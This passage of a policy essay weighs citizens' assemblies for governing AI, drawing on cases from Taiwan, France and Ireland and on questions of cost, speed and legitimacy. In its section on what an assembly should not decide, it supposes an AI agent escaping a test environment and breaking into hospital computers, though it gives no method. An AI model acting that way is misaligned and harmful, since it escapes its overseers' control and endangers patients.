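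Most people, including most politicians, know little about how AI models work. Prospect's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026) recalls a 2018 congressional hearing where Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money if it was free. The writer also asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 members of parliament could properly question AI companies, and it named one. This is not a rigorous survey, and members of parliament have staff and years to learn. Even so, the public's lack of expertise is not by itself a reason to leave decisions about AI to politicians.

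Members of an assembly can hear from experts before they decide, but much depends on who selects the experts, as in a deliberative poll. For the council of 100 Americans, specialists from government and industry would compile the training materials, and a federal body would probably check them. Companies could therefore influence the council's decisions without any contact with its members.

Slowness is a harder objection. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts over 1,000 assemblies and similar events worldwide. DemNext promotes them but concedes that they are slow, expensive and difficult to expand. Its *AI governance* suggests that slowing decisions down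 just enough to make them legitimate and safe may be a benefit. That is true if the decision waits for the assembly, but if companies carry on in the meantime, the assembly's advice may be about models that are already out of date.

Some assemblies are quick. When scammers in Taiwan used fake videos of celebrities to advertise bogus investments, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what it should do. It then chose a representative group of 447 people by lot from thousands of volunteers. They met in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals on the same day. The organisers reported that 85% supported the resulting measures, which included making platforms liable for losses, and parliament later passed a law with support from several parties. But people would need longer to understand the risks of training a new model than those of scam advertisements,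 which are already familiar. Taiwan also had a government ready to act, whereas no parliament could turn a worldwide assembly's answer into law.

Himmelreich's worry about cost also applies more strongly to a worldwide assembly. Organisers can make it easier for poor people to attend by paying members and providing childcare. A global assembly would also need interpreters for dozens of languages, internet connections for people who have none, and protection for anyone whose government disliked their views. A badly funded assembly would tend to fill with educated people who speak English.

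### Participation as publicity

A company can also hold a consultation mainly to look good. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essays, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online participation can attract many people and still give them no real influence, unless institutions commit to using the results.

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate shows that an assembly can disappoint its members even when the government takes it seriously. In 2019 President Macron promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. Over nine months, the 150 members produced 149 proposals. The government then dropped or weakened many of them, and in 2021 the members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. In Ireland, members of an assembly on abortion recommended changing the constitution in 2017, parliament put the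 question to a referendum, and two-thirds of voters agreed in 2018. The Irish assembly had no more power to bind the government than the French one, but its main recommendation went to the voters, whose decision was binding.

The Democracy Levels can expose some empty promises if a company has to name its level before the process starts. A company that openly asks for advice at level 1 isn't misleading anyone. But if a company announces that "the public will decide" and keeps the right to ignore their answer, participants have grounds for complaint.

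The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to lotteries and deliberation and too little to lasting democratic publics, which shape how people act together over time. An assembly breaks up after its final meeting, which may leave nobody to make a company keep its word, whereas a union or political party can come back every year and threaten a strike or a lost election. An assembly on AI would therefore probably achieve more if unions, parties and campaign groups adopted its recommendations, as campaigners on both sides could in Ireland's referendum.

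### What should an assembly not decide?

Some of these objections are much weaker if the assembly has a limited task. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and breaks into a hospital's computers. Somebody has to shut it down, find out how it escaped, decide what risks are acceptable in future tests, and judge whether the company behaved properly.

An assembly should not investigate the escape. The work requires specialists and may have to be finished within hours, and the details could help others attack the same systems. The assembly also should not decide during the emergency whether to disconnect a data centre that other hospitals use. Members could not meet in time, and every hour of delay might give the agent access to more machines.

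But it could set limits in advance on what officials may do in such an emergency. For instance, it might recommend letting officials disconnect a data centre for up to 48 hours without permission, but requiring them to keep hospitals running and publish their reasons afterwards. Officials could then act quickly without inventing their own powers.

An assembly is better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable and what would justify it. Engineers can estimate how likely an agent is to escape, but they have no special authority on whether faster medical research is worth that risk. Once specialists have established the facts, ordinary people can also judge whether the company and the officials kept to the agreed limits.

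The same division of work would improve Landemore and Tang's plan for a credible witness. Engineers from several countries, including rivals, could inspect the chips and training records. The assembly could help decide what pace is safe enough, and question the engineers in public when their reports disagree. But if American and Chinese engineers examined the same data centre and reached opposite conclusions, the assembly could not determine who was right, and each government would probably believe its own engineers.
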